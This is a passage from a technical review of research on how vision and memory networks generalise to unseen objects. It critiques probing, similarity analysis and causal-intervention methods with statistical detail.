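where $a_u(t)$ is the unit's activity at frame $t$ and $z(t)$ is any pattern of interest, such as a list of a hundred entries that marks which object is on display. Arranged as a 10 by 10 grid, with centre patterns along one side and side patterns along the other, the result is a map of the unit's preferences. A unit that responds to one centre pattern, whatever the sides, produces a straight line across the grid. A unit that responds to one object produces a single dot.

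By the paper's criterion, 60% of the units in TEO were selective for features, compared with 30% in MT. The selective units in TEO responded at 71% of the positions on average. Their preferences in the third frame of a scene, just after the eye jumps, were similar to those in the fourth and last frame (a cosine of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for selective units in MT). This is direct evidence of a shared code that also tolerates changes in position, and the probes ranked the two layers in the same order.

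The percentages are only approximate, though. O'Reilly and colleagues scaled each map so that its highest value was 1, averaged it over the hundred objects, and counted a unit as selective if its average was below 0.4. They chose this threshold by trying values until it picked out the maps with clear lines. A unit that responds equally to all objects has an average of 1, and a unit tuned to a single centre pattern has an average of about 0.1. But a unit tuned to a single object would have an average of 0.01, so it would also count as selective. The evidence that the selective units respond to features and not to whole objects therefore comes from the lines in the maps, which the paper shows for only a few units per layer. O'Reilly and colleagues also don't report whether the lines continue through the squares of the withheld objects, which would have connected this analysis to the probes.

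### How much ten objects can show

The probe on TEO read about 70% of novel objects, but how precise is that figure? Each object appears in many views, and the answer depends on how much the results for different views of one object have in common. Suppose there are $K$ objects with $m$ views each, the average accuracy is $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the probe's results on two views of the same object. The standard error of the accuracy is then

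$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{Km}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]}.$$

With ten objects, 36 views of each and an accuracy of 0.7, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points if the views are independent ($\rho = 0$). With a correlation of 0.3, it rises to 8 points. If the probe gets every view of an object right or every view wrong ($\rho = 1$), the extra views add no information, and the standard error is about 14 points. The result then amounts to seven successes in ten attempts, for which the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%. O'Reilly and colleagues do not report accuracy for each object, so the correlation is unknown. It is unlikely to be zero, because some pairs of patterns are more alike than others, and the probe should confuse the similar ones in many positions.

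Even in this worst case, the results show that TEO has a code that extends to new combinations. A probe that was only guessing, with a 10% chance of getting each object right, would get seven or more out of ten right less than once in 100,000 attempts. The 25-point gap between trained and novel objects is also probably real. If the probe could read 95% of all possible objects, a random set of ten would contain seven or fewer readable ones only about 1% of the time.

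The advantage of TEO over V3 on novel objects is less certain. Suppose the V3 probe was correct on four of the ten objects, and the TEO probe was correct on the same four plus three more. If the layers were equally good, all three differences would favour TEO one time in eight by chance. The comparison is stronger if accuracy varied between views, and the progression from V3 through V4 to TEO adds some support. But many of the altered networks differ from the standard one by less than TEO differs from V3, so ten objects may be too few to tell whether their accuracy on novel objects changed.

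This calculation covers only the choice of objects. A network trained again from different random weights might also give a different result. Each run took 12 hours on 64 processors, so most of the published curves show a single run each. O'Reilly and colleagues repeated several of the main conditions and found the results very reliable, but they give no figures for the variation. Repeating a run with the same ten withheld objects would not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of those ten. A better design would have been to train ten networks and withhold a different ten objects from each, so that every object was novel to one network. The worst-case standard error would then drop to between 4 and 5 points. The ten runs would have taken five days on the same processors, a small addition to the 1,160 runs used to develop the model.

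Those 1,160 runs raise a further concern, because the novel objects seem to have guided the network's design even though it never trained on them. O'Reilly and colleagues extensively adjusted the sizes of the layers and the connections between them, and left out any connection that made little difference or made performance worse. They call the decoding of object features the most important indicator of how well the model works. *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar*, the 2021 journal version, also refers to the settings that worked best for generalising to new combinations of these patterns. If the same ten objects were used throughout, some of the 70% may reflect choices that happened to suit them. Testing the final network once on a separate set of withheld objects would have avoided this problem.

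The remaining 30% of errors may occur because TEO contains both a shared code and traces of individual objects, like the joined code in the constructed example, so a little noise could put a novel object in the wrong class. Alternatively, TEO may represent some novel objects wrongly, for example as the trained objects they most resemble. Refitting the probe on some views of the ten objects and testing it on other views would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy rose to 95%, TEO would contain the patterns in a form that the probe's original weights missed.

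These objects are new only as combinations, so the result does not show how TEO would respond to an eleventh centre pattern. O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that the combinatorial design gives the model a good basis for generalising. They argue that real objects are combinatorial too, though in a much larger and less clearly defined space.

### The change of objects and measure in 2021

*Deep Predictive Learning in Vision*, a short conference paper by O'Reilly and Rohrlich (2018), still used the hundred patterns and the probes. In the 2021 version, O'Reilly and colleagues replaced both. They showed the model eight-frame films of moving, rotating three-dimensional objects, 156 in all, from 20 everyday categories such as cars, staplers and traffic cones. They also added a layer called TE above TEO.

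They withheld none of the objects, reasoning that the usual worries about overfitting do not apply because the films contained 512,000 different images and the network received no category labels. This is a fair answer to the concern that the network might have memorised the correct labels, but it does not address whether the network's code would extend to another object, which was tested earlier with the ten withheld patterns.

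Instead of probes, the study used representational similarity analysis, which correlates a layer's activity vectors for every pair of objects and collects the results in a table. In V1, the input layer, the table reflects how similar the raw pictures are. The tables differed more and more from V1's in higher layers of the "what" pathway, and in TE the objects fell into five groups that roughly matched their shapes: pyramid-like, tall, round, boxy and wide. The average correlation between different frames of the same object in TE was 0.90, so the representation changed little when an object moved or rotated. Thirty volunteers judged which pairs of objects were more alike, and their answers followed the same five groups. Two comparison networks that learned to predict frames by standard backpropagation did not develop this structure.

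O'Reilly and colleagues chose the five groups partly by judgement. They started from their own impression of the shapes, which they describe as subjective, and then searched for the grouping that best separated similar from dissimilar objects in TE. The search improved the score only from 0.51 to 0.55, and did so by shrinking the tall and round groups to one object each. They kept the original five groups because those also fitted the volunteers' answers well.

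They gave up probes because a probe can decode many properties that a layer does not represent directly, and because decoding had not been very sensitive to differences between layers in their earlier work with the simple patterns. That objection is strongest for accuracy on trained objects. On novel objects, the 2017 probes showed a large difference between V3 and TEO, although the small number of objects made the estimate imprecise.

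Similarity analysis has an advantage here because it has no fitted weights that could memorise answers. It can distinguish the two codes of the constructed example using trained objects alone, since the cosine between any two objects is 0 in code A but 0.5 in code B when the objects share a pattern. The groups in TE are therefore good evidence that the 156 objects share parts of a code, but they don't show where an object from outside that set would fall. To find out, O'Reilly and colleagues would have had to show the trained network unfamiliar objects and check whether each fell in the group that matched its shape.

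## Whether an invariance learned on some objects extends to new classes

The ten withheld objects in the previous experiment were new only as combinations of familiar parts. Objects from new classes may also have unfamiliar parts. For these, researchers usually ask the more limited question of whether a network that has learned to represent different views of its training objects alike also represents different views of an unfamiliar object alike. Two studies with very different networks seem to have opposite results.

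### VisNet and its six rotating solids

VisNet is a four-layer model of the visual cortex that has 1,024 cells per layer and learns without labels. In *Learning view invariant recognition with partially occluded objects*, Tromans, Higgins and Stringer (2012) trained it on a cone, a cube, a cylinder, a star, a dodecahedron and an irregular many-sided solid. The objects appeared in pairs and rotated 360 degrees in one-degree steps. The irregular solid was always partly hidden behind its partner.

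As in O'Reilly and colleagues' model, only the most strongly driven cells in each layer stay active. A Hebbian rule then strengthens connections between cells that are active together. The connection from cell $j$ to cell $i$ in the next layer grows by $\alpha y_i x_j$, where $x_j$ and $y_i$ are the two cells' activities and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Neighbouring views of an object activate many of the same inputs, so a cell that is active for one view tends to be active for the next, and training gradually connects it to the inputs for the whole circle of views.

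To measure the result, Tromans and colleagues calculated how much information a cell's responses $R$ carry about an object $s$:

$$I(s,R) = \sum_{r} P(r\mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{P(r\mid s)}{P(r)}.$$

Suppose a cell is active for every view of the cube and silent for the other five objects. It is active with probability 1 when the cube is shown and with probability 1/6 over all six objects, so it carries $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits about the cube, the maximum. A cell that is active for three of the six objects carries 1 bit about each.

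After training, many cells in the top layer reached the maximum of 2.58 bits of information. Tromans and colleagues then showed the network six novel objects, including a pyramid, in the same places, and no cell reached the maximum. One cell that had been active for all 360 views of the dodecahedron and for no other trained object responded weakly to short stretches of views of several novel objects.

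They ran this test to check that the cells had not simply learned locations. A cell tuned to a location would respond to any object placed there, so they wanted the cells to fail on novel objects. As a test of whether invariance extends, however, the measure is extremely strict, because it requires a single cell that responds to one novel object and no other. Code B in the constructed example is shared and extends perfectly, but it would also fail, because each of its units responds to ten objects and so cannot reach the maximum for any one of them.

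Tromans and colleagues also measured the information in 30 cells together, taking the five most informative cells for each object. A decoder guessed the object from the cells' joint activity, and they calculated how much information its guesses carried about the true object. The result was over 2.5 bits for trained objects, 1.7 bits for novel ones, and 1.1 bits for an untrained network. If the decoder's mistakes were spread evenly over the other five objects, these values would correspond to about 99%, 86% and 72% correct, compared with 17% by chance.

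So the top layer distinguished the novel objects to a considerable degree, although the decoder, unlike the network, had already seen them. It is harder to judge how much training the network helped, because Tromans and colleagues tested the untrained network only on the original six objects.

### Fifty objects from ten classes

In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) reported much better results with standard convolutional networks. They distinguished trained invariance, which covers new members of trained classes, from online invariance, which covers an unfamiliar object after a single view of it. People have online invariance to a large extent. A standard test of an image classifier measures only trained invariance.

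The images showed three-dimensional computer models of objects, rendered as plain shapes on a black background. Seven networks learned to classify objects into ten classes, including benches, bottles, buses and knives, from 250 objects in each class. Each network trained with one kind of change: position, rotation in the picture plane, size, brightness, contrast or viewpoint. The viewpoint changes came from 90 camera positions around each object. An eighth network learned, without class names, to detect whether two images showed the same object.

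All the tests used ten other classes, such as aeroplanes, chairs and guitars. Biscione and Bowers compared activity vectors directly rather than retraining the networks to name these classes, because retraining can erase what a network learned earlier. Each trial had a target image and five candidates, one of which showed the same object after another random change. They picked the candidate whose vector in the last layer had the highest cosine with the target's. The choice was correct about 90% of the time for every change except viewpoint, where accuracy was about 70%. Guessing would give 20%. On photographs of real objects, accuracy for viewpoint fell to about 60%.

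The network that compared pairs gave similar results. On pairs from the novel classes, it was right 95% to 99% of the time for five of the changes and 83% for viewpoint. Versions trained without any of these changes stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. A network can therefore learn an invariance that extends to new classes without class names.

Like similarity analysis, cosines cannot store answers. But a layer that gives almost the same vector to everything would appear perfectly invariant. Biscione and Bowers corrected for this with

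$$\tilde I = \frac{I-U}{1-U},$$

where $I$ is the average cosine between two versions of the same object and $U$ is the average cosine between versions of different objects. If $I$ is 0.9 and $U$ is 0.8, for example, the adjusted score is only 0.5. The networks trained with changes scored high on this measure too. In the networks trained without them, the scores dropped sharply after even small changes, and a car rotated by 90° could have nearly the same vector as a horse rotated by 5°.

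Training on five objects per class, fifty in all, gave about the same accuracy in the choice task as training on 500 per class. But this task is fairly coarse. If each candidate was equally likely to come from any of the ten novel classes, about two trials in three contained no wrong candidate from the target's own class. A layer that encodes only an object's rough shape could match a rotated guitar to another guitar-shaped image when the alternatives are a sofa, a car and a lamp.

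Learning invariance to one change also did not make networks invariant to others. Networks trained on shifted objects did no better on rotated ones than networks trained on unchanged objects. The only exception was brightness and contrast, where training on either helped with the other. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) supports this with artificial images. Success on a new task depended more on whether a network had learned the invariances the task required than on the number of training images, the architecture or how the training classes related to the new ones.

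### What could explain the difference

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. VisNet's objects rotated in depth, so its results are comparable only with the viewpoint condition, where the convolutional networks did worst. Biscione and Bowers ran the choice task only on novel classes, and their networks may have done better on trained classes, as VisNet did. They also did not look for single units devoted to one novel object. A network that represents objects by shared features would probably have few such units, so the complete absence of them in VisNet is mostly due to the measure.

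The learning rule is one possible explanation for the drop from 2.5 to 1.7 bits. VisNet's rule links particular inputs to a particular cell and does not favour solutions that also work for other shapes. Biscione and Bowers' networks had to give the same label to many differently shaped benches at every angle, which is easier with features that tolerate rotation in general.

However, a network trained with a Hebbian rule can extend what it learns to new objects. In *Local minimization of prediction errors drives learning of invariant object representations*, Brucklacher, Bohté and colleagues (2023) trained a network with such a rule on short films of handwritten digits, each undergoing a change such as a shift or a rotation. Once the network had trained on more than 100 films, a linear probe on its top layer recognised over 60% of digits that the network had not trained on, and over 75% in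 a larger version of the network. Guessing would give 10%. The new digits belonged to the same ten classes as the old ones, so this test is easier than testing on a pyramid after training on a cone and a cube. But the result suggests that VisNet's six objects may have limited it more than its learning rule did.

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, more directly varied the number of objects shown in every orientation. They trained networks to tell 50 objects apart, such as 50 model aeroplanes, showing between 10 and 40 of them in every orientation and the rest in only a narrow range. With the total number of images held constant, networks that saw more objects in every orientation were better at recognising the remaining objects in orientations they had not seen them in. This also happened when the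 two groups came from different categories, such as aeroplanes and the angular block figures that psychologists use to study mental rotation.

Cooper and colleagues found a benefit from more objects, while Biscione and Bowers found none, perhaps because telling one aeroplane from 49 others requires a more precise representation than telling a guitar from a sofa. Most of the improvement was for orientations that could be reached by rotating a familiar picture in its own plane. Rotation in depth, unlike rotation in the plane, reveals new surfaces, which may also be why viewpoint was the hardest change for Biscione and Bowers' networks.

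To find out how the invariance spreads, Cooper and colleagues compared the average activity of single units at familiar orientations, $a$, and at new ones, $b$, using the score $1-|a-b|/(a+b)$. The scores were higher where the network recognised objects better, and the scores for the two groups of objects rose and fell together. The researchers take this as evidence that units tuned to features common to both groups extend the invariance from one group to the other. However, they included only units that were strongly active at both sets of orientations. This excluded units that responded strongly at familiar orientations but not at new ones, so the scores probably overstate how invariant the layer is as a whole.

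Given these studies, VisNet's drop in information on novel objects is most likely due to the small number of training objects. Training VisNet on fifty solids and then giving it the choice task would test this directly.

### Classes with only a few examples

Training on many objects does not guarantee that a network learns an invariance for every class. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, trained networks to recognise 49 handwritten Japanese characters from sets of 7,864 images in which the largest class had 4,828 examples and the smallest had five. In one version they rotated each image by a random angle, and in two others they changed the background brightness or the stroke thickness. These changes affect every character in the same way, so a network could in principle learn to ignore them on the large classes and then ignore them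 on the small ones too.

They measured invariance by the change in the network's output when they transformed a test image $x$ into $x'$:

$$\mathrm{eKLD} = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\left[\sum_j P(j\mid x)\,\log\frac{P(j\mid x)}{P(j\mid x')}\right].$$

Here $P(j\mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to label $j$. The result is 0 if the transformation never changes the probabilities. For all three transformations, the result was steadily higher for smaller classes, so the networks were much less invariant on rare characters than on common ones. Showing the rare characters more often later in training helped but did not remove the trend.

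This is surprising next to Biscione and Bowers' result, because a class with five examples should be easier than a class with none. One possible reason is that the network trained on the rare classes. A network given five images of a character, each at a different angle, can learn them using features that depend on those angles, and nothing in the training penalises this. Biscione and Bowers' novel classes had no such influence on the weights. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, every class had the same number of original images, and the large classes contained only more transformed copies of them. The trend remained, so the small classes mainly lacked variety in the transformations. Zhou and colleagues leave the cause open.

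The way invariance is measured may also explain part of the gap between rare and common characters. The measure depends on the network's output probabilities, and the output weights for a rare class are learned from very few images. A small change in the last hidden layer could therefore change those probabilities a lot, even if that layer is nearly as invariant for rare characters as for common ones. We could check this by freezing the network, fitting a linear probe on equal numbers of images from every class, and testing it on transformed images. If the probe were equally reliable for rare and common characters, most of the problem would lie in the output weights.

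The training images contained enough information to learn an invariance that covers all classes. Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to generate transformed versions of an image without telling it the image's class, and it produced convincing changes of background and stroke thickness even for the rarest characters. Adding its images to the best classifier's training data raised average accuracy across classes from 54% to 59% for backgrounds and from 50% to 57% for stroke thickness. For photographs of German traffic signs, accuracy rose from 77% to 81%. Accuracy did not improve on a collection of 8,142 species of plants and animals, possibly because the generator was too weak to vary an image without losing the details that identify the species.

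### Which layer extends best to withheld classes

On trained classes, probes usually do better in later layers, as Alain and Bengio found in ResNet-50. Two studies from the same group at Yale tested whether this also holds for classes withheld from training. In *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification*, Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker (2024) used over 100,000 images of Chinese characters by 20 calligraphers. They trained seven networks, already pretrained on ordinary photographs, to identify 15 of the calligraphers until each was at least 95% accurate. Recognising a calligrapher requires ignoring which character is on the page, and they tested whether this invariance to the character extends to the other five calligraphers.

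For each layer, they ran an algorithm that sorted the activity vectors for the five withheld calligraphers into five clusters without using labels. They then scored how well the clusters matched the true calligraphers, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. In their best layers, the networks scored between 0.62 and 0.79 on withheld calligraphers and between 0.80 and 0.95 on trained ones. Accuracy on the training task did not predict the scores for withheld calligraphers. Two networks with 99% accuracy scored 0.63 and 0.79. As training continued, accuracy kept rising while the score for withheld calligraphers often levelled off or fell.

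In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) repeated the experiment with six of the networks and added a linear probe. They fitted the probe on 500 images from the withheld classes and tested it on 360 others. They also ran the same tests on everyday photographs, training on 15 classes and withholding five kinds of flower that were also missing from the pretraining labels. The table gives the score of each network's best layer on the withheld classes.

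| Network | Calligraphers, clustering | Calligraphers, linear probe | Flowers, clustering | Flowers, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.68 | 97% | 0.26 | 90% |
| Swin | 0.59 | 93% | 0.04 | 67% |
| PViT | 0.76 | 95% | 0.21 | 82% |
| CvT | 0.63 | 96% | 0.15 | 80% |
| PoolFormer | 0.78 | 96% | 0.22 | 83% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.50 | 96% | 0.15 | 80% |

ConvNeXt V2 is clearly the worst network at clustering images by calligrapher, but a linear probe on it is about as accurate as one on the other networks. Clustering treats all directions in a layer as equally important, so differences between calligraphers can get lost among larger differences between characters. A probe can give those larger differences no weight. The high probe scores therefore show that the layers contain the information needed to separate the withheld classes, even though the low clustering scores show that other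 differences between the images are larger.

The researchers fitted the probe on the withheld classes, so its accuracy is not evidence of a shared code. Much of that accuracy may also come from the pretraining, since features learned from millions of photographs could help to separate flowers or handwriting before any further training. Fitting the same probe on each network before that further training would show how much training on the 15 classes added. The smaller differences between networks are also uncertain, because the standard error of an 80% accuracy on 360 test images is about 2 percentage points. Averaging over three training runs reduces the effect of chance somewhat.

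The layer that did best on withheld classes varied by network. It was in the first third of ViT, in the last stage of Swin, and in the middle of several others. The best layer was usually the same for calligraphers and flowers, and the measures mostly agreed on it, so its position seems to depend more on the architecture than on the images. Fitting a probe only to the last layer, as is common, could therefore underestimate how far a network's representations extend. It is fairer to probe every layer, choose one using some of the withheld classes, and report its accuracy on the rest. If the same classes were used for both steps, the chosen layer might look good partly by luck.

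### Viewpoint in current vision models

Viewpoint remains difficult for large pretrained models. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examined such models' features on 590,400 views of 8,200 household objects and on photographs of about 19,000 real ones. The features were unstable at some viewpoints, which significantly affected applications that relied on them. In 2026, Biscione and colleagues ran nine of their MindSet experiments on 15 recent networks, but did not include the viewpoint test.

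A model trained on several views at once has reached human accuracy on unfamiliar shapes. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a network trained to predict the depth of each point and the position of each camera from several photographs of a scene. Each trial showed two images of one object from different viewpoints and one image of another object, and the task was to find the odd one out. The objects ranged from chairs and cars to computer-generated nonsense shapes. VGGT was never trained on this task, and Bonnen and colleagues fitted no probe. Instead, they ran the images through the network in pairs and used its estimate of how reliable its depth predictions were, on the assumption that this estimate would be lower when the two images showed different objects.

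On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83 and people scored 79, a difference that could be due to chance. DINOv2, an image model that processes each picture separately and supplies VGGT's input features, scored 28. In a choice between three images, these scores would correspond to about 89%, 86% and 52% correct. The agreement between VGGT and people held for nonsense shapes as well as familiar objects, so VGGT's success does not depend on knowing the object's class. This is a large advance on the networks of 2021, for which unfamiliar objects from new viewpoints were the hardest test.

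Part of the gap between the two models may come from how they were read out. Bonnen and colleagues compared images in DINOv2 by the cosine between their whole activity vectors, which can miss information that a linear probe would find, as clustering did for the calligraphers. Training on multiple views was also not enough by itself, since three other models trained that way did not reach human accuracy.

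VGGT may solve the task by comparing two images directly to find corresponding parts, rather than by forming an invariant representation of each object. Bonnen and colleagues found that, in a middle layer, a point on the object in one image drew most of its input from the matching part of the same object in the other image, even though that part had moved. They showed this only for hand-picked points on example trials. If VGGT does work this way, a probe that reads one image at a time would miss much of what allows it to recognise a new object from another side.

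For each trial, they also looked for the earliest of VGGT's 24 layers from which the similarities between images gave the right answer in every layer through the last. People took longer on trials that VGGT solved in later layers, from about 3.2 seconds for the earliest group to 4.2 for the latest. The correlation was 0.80 across groups of trials, but only 0.16 across single trials after allowing for the model's confidence. Harder matches therefore seem to need more layers. This does not show that the last layer is best for new objects, because the method leaves out any trial that a middle layer gets right and the last layer gets wrong.

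## Working-memory networks: is the decoded information used?

Even if a probe succeeds on new objects, the network may not use the information the probe reads. Removing the TEO layer from O'Reilly and colleagues' model made its predictions worse, but this also removed everything else in the layer. A more targeted test changes only the property that the probe reads, then checks whether the network's answer changes to match. In *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models of working memory*, Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) tried this on networks that compare each object with one shown earlier.

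### The task and the networks

In an N-back task, pictures appear one at a time, and the network must decide whether each one matches the picture N steps before. Lei and colleagues used 1, 2 and 3 steps and matched pictures by location, identity or category, which gives nine tasks. In the 2-back category task, if the network is shown a chair, a car and then a different chair, it should answer "match" at the third picture. It should answer "no action" for the first two pictures, which have nothing to match. Each trial had six pictures, and the network had to keep up to three objects in memory while new ones arrived.

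Each picture showed one of eight computer-modelled objects, two from each of four categories, at various angles and in one of four locations. A pretrained ResNet-50 turned each picture into features. Probes on these features decoded location and category perfectly and identity with 99.6% accuracy, so the information was available before the memory stage.

The memory stage was a recurrent network, whose hidden layer receives its own previous activity as well as the new input. In the simplest ("vanilla") kind, the activity at step $t$ is

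$$h_t = f(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t + b),$$

where $x_t$ combines the picture's features with a code for the current task and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Lei and colleagues also trained two gated kinds, the GRU and the LSTM. Their gates are numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the input and the previous activity, that control how much of the old activity to keep. Some networks learned a single task, some learned all three properties at one value of N, and some learned all nine tasks.

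### New angles and new objects

Vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs all exceeded 95% accuracy on the training pictures and 90% on the same objects at new angles. Accuracy was substantially lower on new objects from the four trained categories. Vanilla networks did worse than GRUs and LSTMs with the same number of parameters.

The drop on new objects could mean different things in different tasks. In the location task, the correct answer doesn't depend on which object is shown, so an error would suggest that an unfamiliar object disturbs the code for position. In the category task, the network has to group a new car with the only two cars it was trained on. In the identity task, it has to tell apart objects that it never learned to distinguish. A code with a separate pattern for each of the eight training objects would solve the identity task for those objects but might be useless for any others.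 Reporting accuracy separately for each task would help to identify the cause of the drop.

Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for the cause or analyse how the networks represent new objects. They also trained networks on eight categories with four objects in each, but tested those networks only at new angles. We therefore don't know whether more training objects would have helped, as they did for Cooper and colleagues.

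### Moving a probe between tasks and moments

The probes were support vector classifiers, which place a linear boundary that leaves a wide gap between the classes. Each separated one value from the rest, such as the bottom-left location from the other three. All reached at least 85% accuracy on activity not used for fitting. That is less impressive if the classes were unbalanced, because always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time for a location or category and 87.5% for an identity.

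Networks trained on a single task did not generally preserve properties the task did not require. Those trained on several properties preserved all of them, even though the input indicated which one was relevant on each trial. Lei and colleagues then measured cross-condition generalisation, which is whether a probe fitted in one situation still works in another.

| Probe fitted on activity from | Probe tested on activity from | Result |
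|---|---|---|
| One task | Another task | Good in vanilla networks, poor in GRUs and LSTMs |
| The step when an object appears | Later steps, with that object in memory | Poor, but better when the network has to recall the object |
| The step when one object appears | The step when another object appears | Almost as good as on the original step |

Gates may explain the difference between tasks. They can multiply a unit's activity by a different amount in each task, whereas the task code in a vanilla network only adds to a unit's input. Lei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

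Probes fitted when an object appeared did not keep working at later steps, but new probes fitted at those steps could still read the information. It had moved to other directions in the hidden layer, which rules out a simple memory where each object sits in a fixed slot. Lei and colleagues found that a rotation could approximate the move. The good fit is weak evidence by itself, because any four equally spaced directions can be rotated onto any other four with the same spacing. Swapping the rotations was more informative. The rotation for one object also worked for another object that had been in memory equally long, but not for the same object one step later. The networks therefore seem to organise memory by how long ago each object appeared.

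Lei and colleagues fitted and tested all of these probes on the same eight objects, so a network with an item-specific code could pass every test in the table if its patterns changed in the same way with age.

### Pushing the hidden state across the boundary

For the causal test, Lei and colleagues selected trials on which the answer was "match" and fitted probes that distinguish two values of a property. They took the hidden state $h$ from the step when the first object appeared and moved it in the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary:

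$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Here $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $\alpha$ is the distance moved. If the probe's original score is $s = w\cdot h + b$, the state crosses the boundary at $\alpha = s/\lVert w\rVert$, which is the shortest move that changes the probe's answer. Lei and colleagues passed the altered state back into the network with the matching second object and recorded the probabilities of the three responses for moves of different sizes.

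As the state crossed the boundary, the probability of "match" fell significantly and the probability of "no action" rose. The probability of "non-match" hardly changed on average, although it became more variable. Lei and colleagues conclude that the network uses the information their probes decode.

The result shows that the network's response is sensitive to these directions. But if the push had replaced "car" with "chair" in memory, the network should have answered "non-match" when a second car appeared. "No action" is the right answer when there is nothing to compare yet, so the push may have damaged the memory, or the network's record of its place in the sequence, without storing another value. Lei and colleagues also don't describe a control that pushed the state equally far in random directions. If random pushes had the same effect, the result would not be specific to the decoded property.

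A stronger version would use trials where the objects differ. Pushing the first object's state towards the second object's value should then make the network answer "match", which general damage is less likely to cause.

### Available information and used information

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found clear mismatches in both directions between the information that can be decoded from a network and the information it uses. They trained a vision transformer to count the black shapes in a picture. This type of network has an activity vector for each patch of the picture and a summary vector from which it produces its answer. Huang and Chang fitted linear probes for the count. They also copied individual vectors from the network's run on one picture into its run on another to see whether the answer changed.

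In the final layers, probes decoded the count with over 90% accuracy from a patch containing an object, but replacing that patch's vector did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate on such patches, but replacing an object's vector in a one-object picture with the same object's vector from a two-object picture could change the answer from one to two.

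Probe accuracy therefore measures what information is available in a layer, and can overestimate or underestimate what the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. The direction of the change matters as well as its size, so the rise in "no action" is a problem for the working-memory result.

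A failed intervention doesn't prove that information is never used. In Huang and Chang's network, the summary vector already contained the count in the middle layers, but replacing it there had no effect. They suggest that the network was still writing information from the patches into the summary vector, which would have overwritten the replacement.

### Why a good probe can give a poor direction

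Even when a network uses a property, moving a layer's activity along the probe's weights may not change the value the network uses. Suppose a layer has two units with activities $h_1 = s + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $s$ is 1 for a car and −1 for a chair, and $n$ is noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probe $h_1 - h_2$ cancels the noise and equals $s$ exactly. Without noise, a car produces the state (1, 0) and a chair produces (−1, 0). The shortest move that changes the probe's score from 1 to −1 follows the probe's weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the next layer uses only $h_1$, it receives 0, halfway between a car and a chair. Moving along the difference between the two class averages would have reached (−1, 0), the state a chair produces.

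*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general form of the weights for a common type of probe. They are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma$ describes how activity varies within each class. The weights point in the same direction as $\Delta\mu$ when activity within each class varies equally in every direction, but in real networks it usually doesn't.

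The fitting method also affects the direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. Along each principal direction of the activity, the fitted weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance between activity in that direction and the property, $\sigma^2$ is the activity's variance, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ is now the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction that barely varies can receive a very large weight from a tiny covariance, even if the network ignores that direction. In our two-unit example, a penalty of $\lambda/n = 0.1$ changes the weights from 1 and −1 to about 0.90 and −0.08, so a push changes mainly $h_1$.

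Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B, using probes for people's birth years. They replaced a person's coordinate along the probe's direction with that of someone born in another decade, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. With the unpenalised probe, the typical error was 3.7 decades, the same as with no intervention. It fell to 2.7 with the best ridge probe and 2.5 with a direction optimised for the intervention. The unpenalised probe had the lowest decoding error of the three on the data used to fit it. Lei and colleagues penalised their probes, but they chose the penalty strength by cross-validating the decoding, which does not necessarily give the best direction for an intervention.

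The angles between probe directions are also an uncertain guide. An earlier conference abstract by the same team, *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in models of working memory* (2024), reported that the recurrent networks made the directions for different features more nearly perpendicular than in ResNet-50. The full paper found the opposite, although the networks still performed well.

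### States the network never enters

In the two-unit example, the push to (0, 1) also creates a state that the network would almost never produce, because $h_2$ would be ten standard deviations from its usual value. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that an intervention can create an unnatural state even when each changed value is normal by itself. For example, if natural states fill a circle of radius $r$, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point $1.41r$ from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods produce such states.

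Some departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and these pathways can produce the expected answer. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in language models to measure how often interventions succeed through them. When Liu optimised the intervention's direction for success on GPT-2, nearly all successes relied mainly on the planted pathway. Penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share to under 5%. The optimised direction that Emneby and colleagues used as a reference could also rely on pathways that ordinary inputs don't activate.

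Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the altered states with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a 2026 study of language models, did this and found that its altered states stayed within the normal range of variation. It also altered the activity at a neighbouring position in the text. The states there moved about as far, but the effect on the model's answers was very different, so general disruption could not explain the main result. A similar control would have made the rise in "no action" much easier to interpret.

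### Interventions on objects and attributes withheld from the probe

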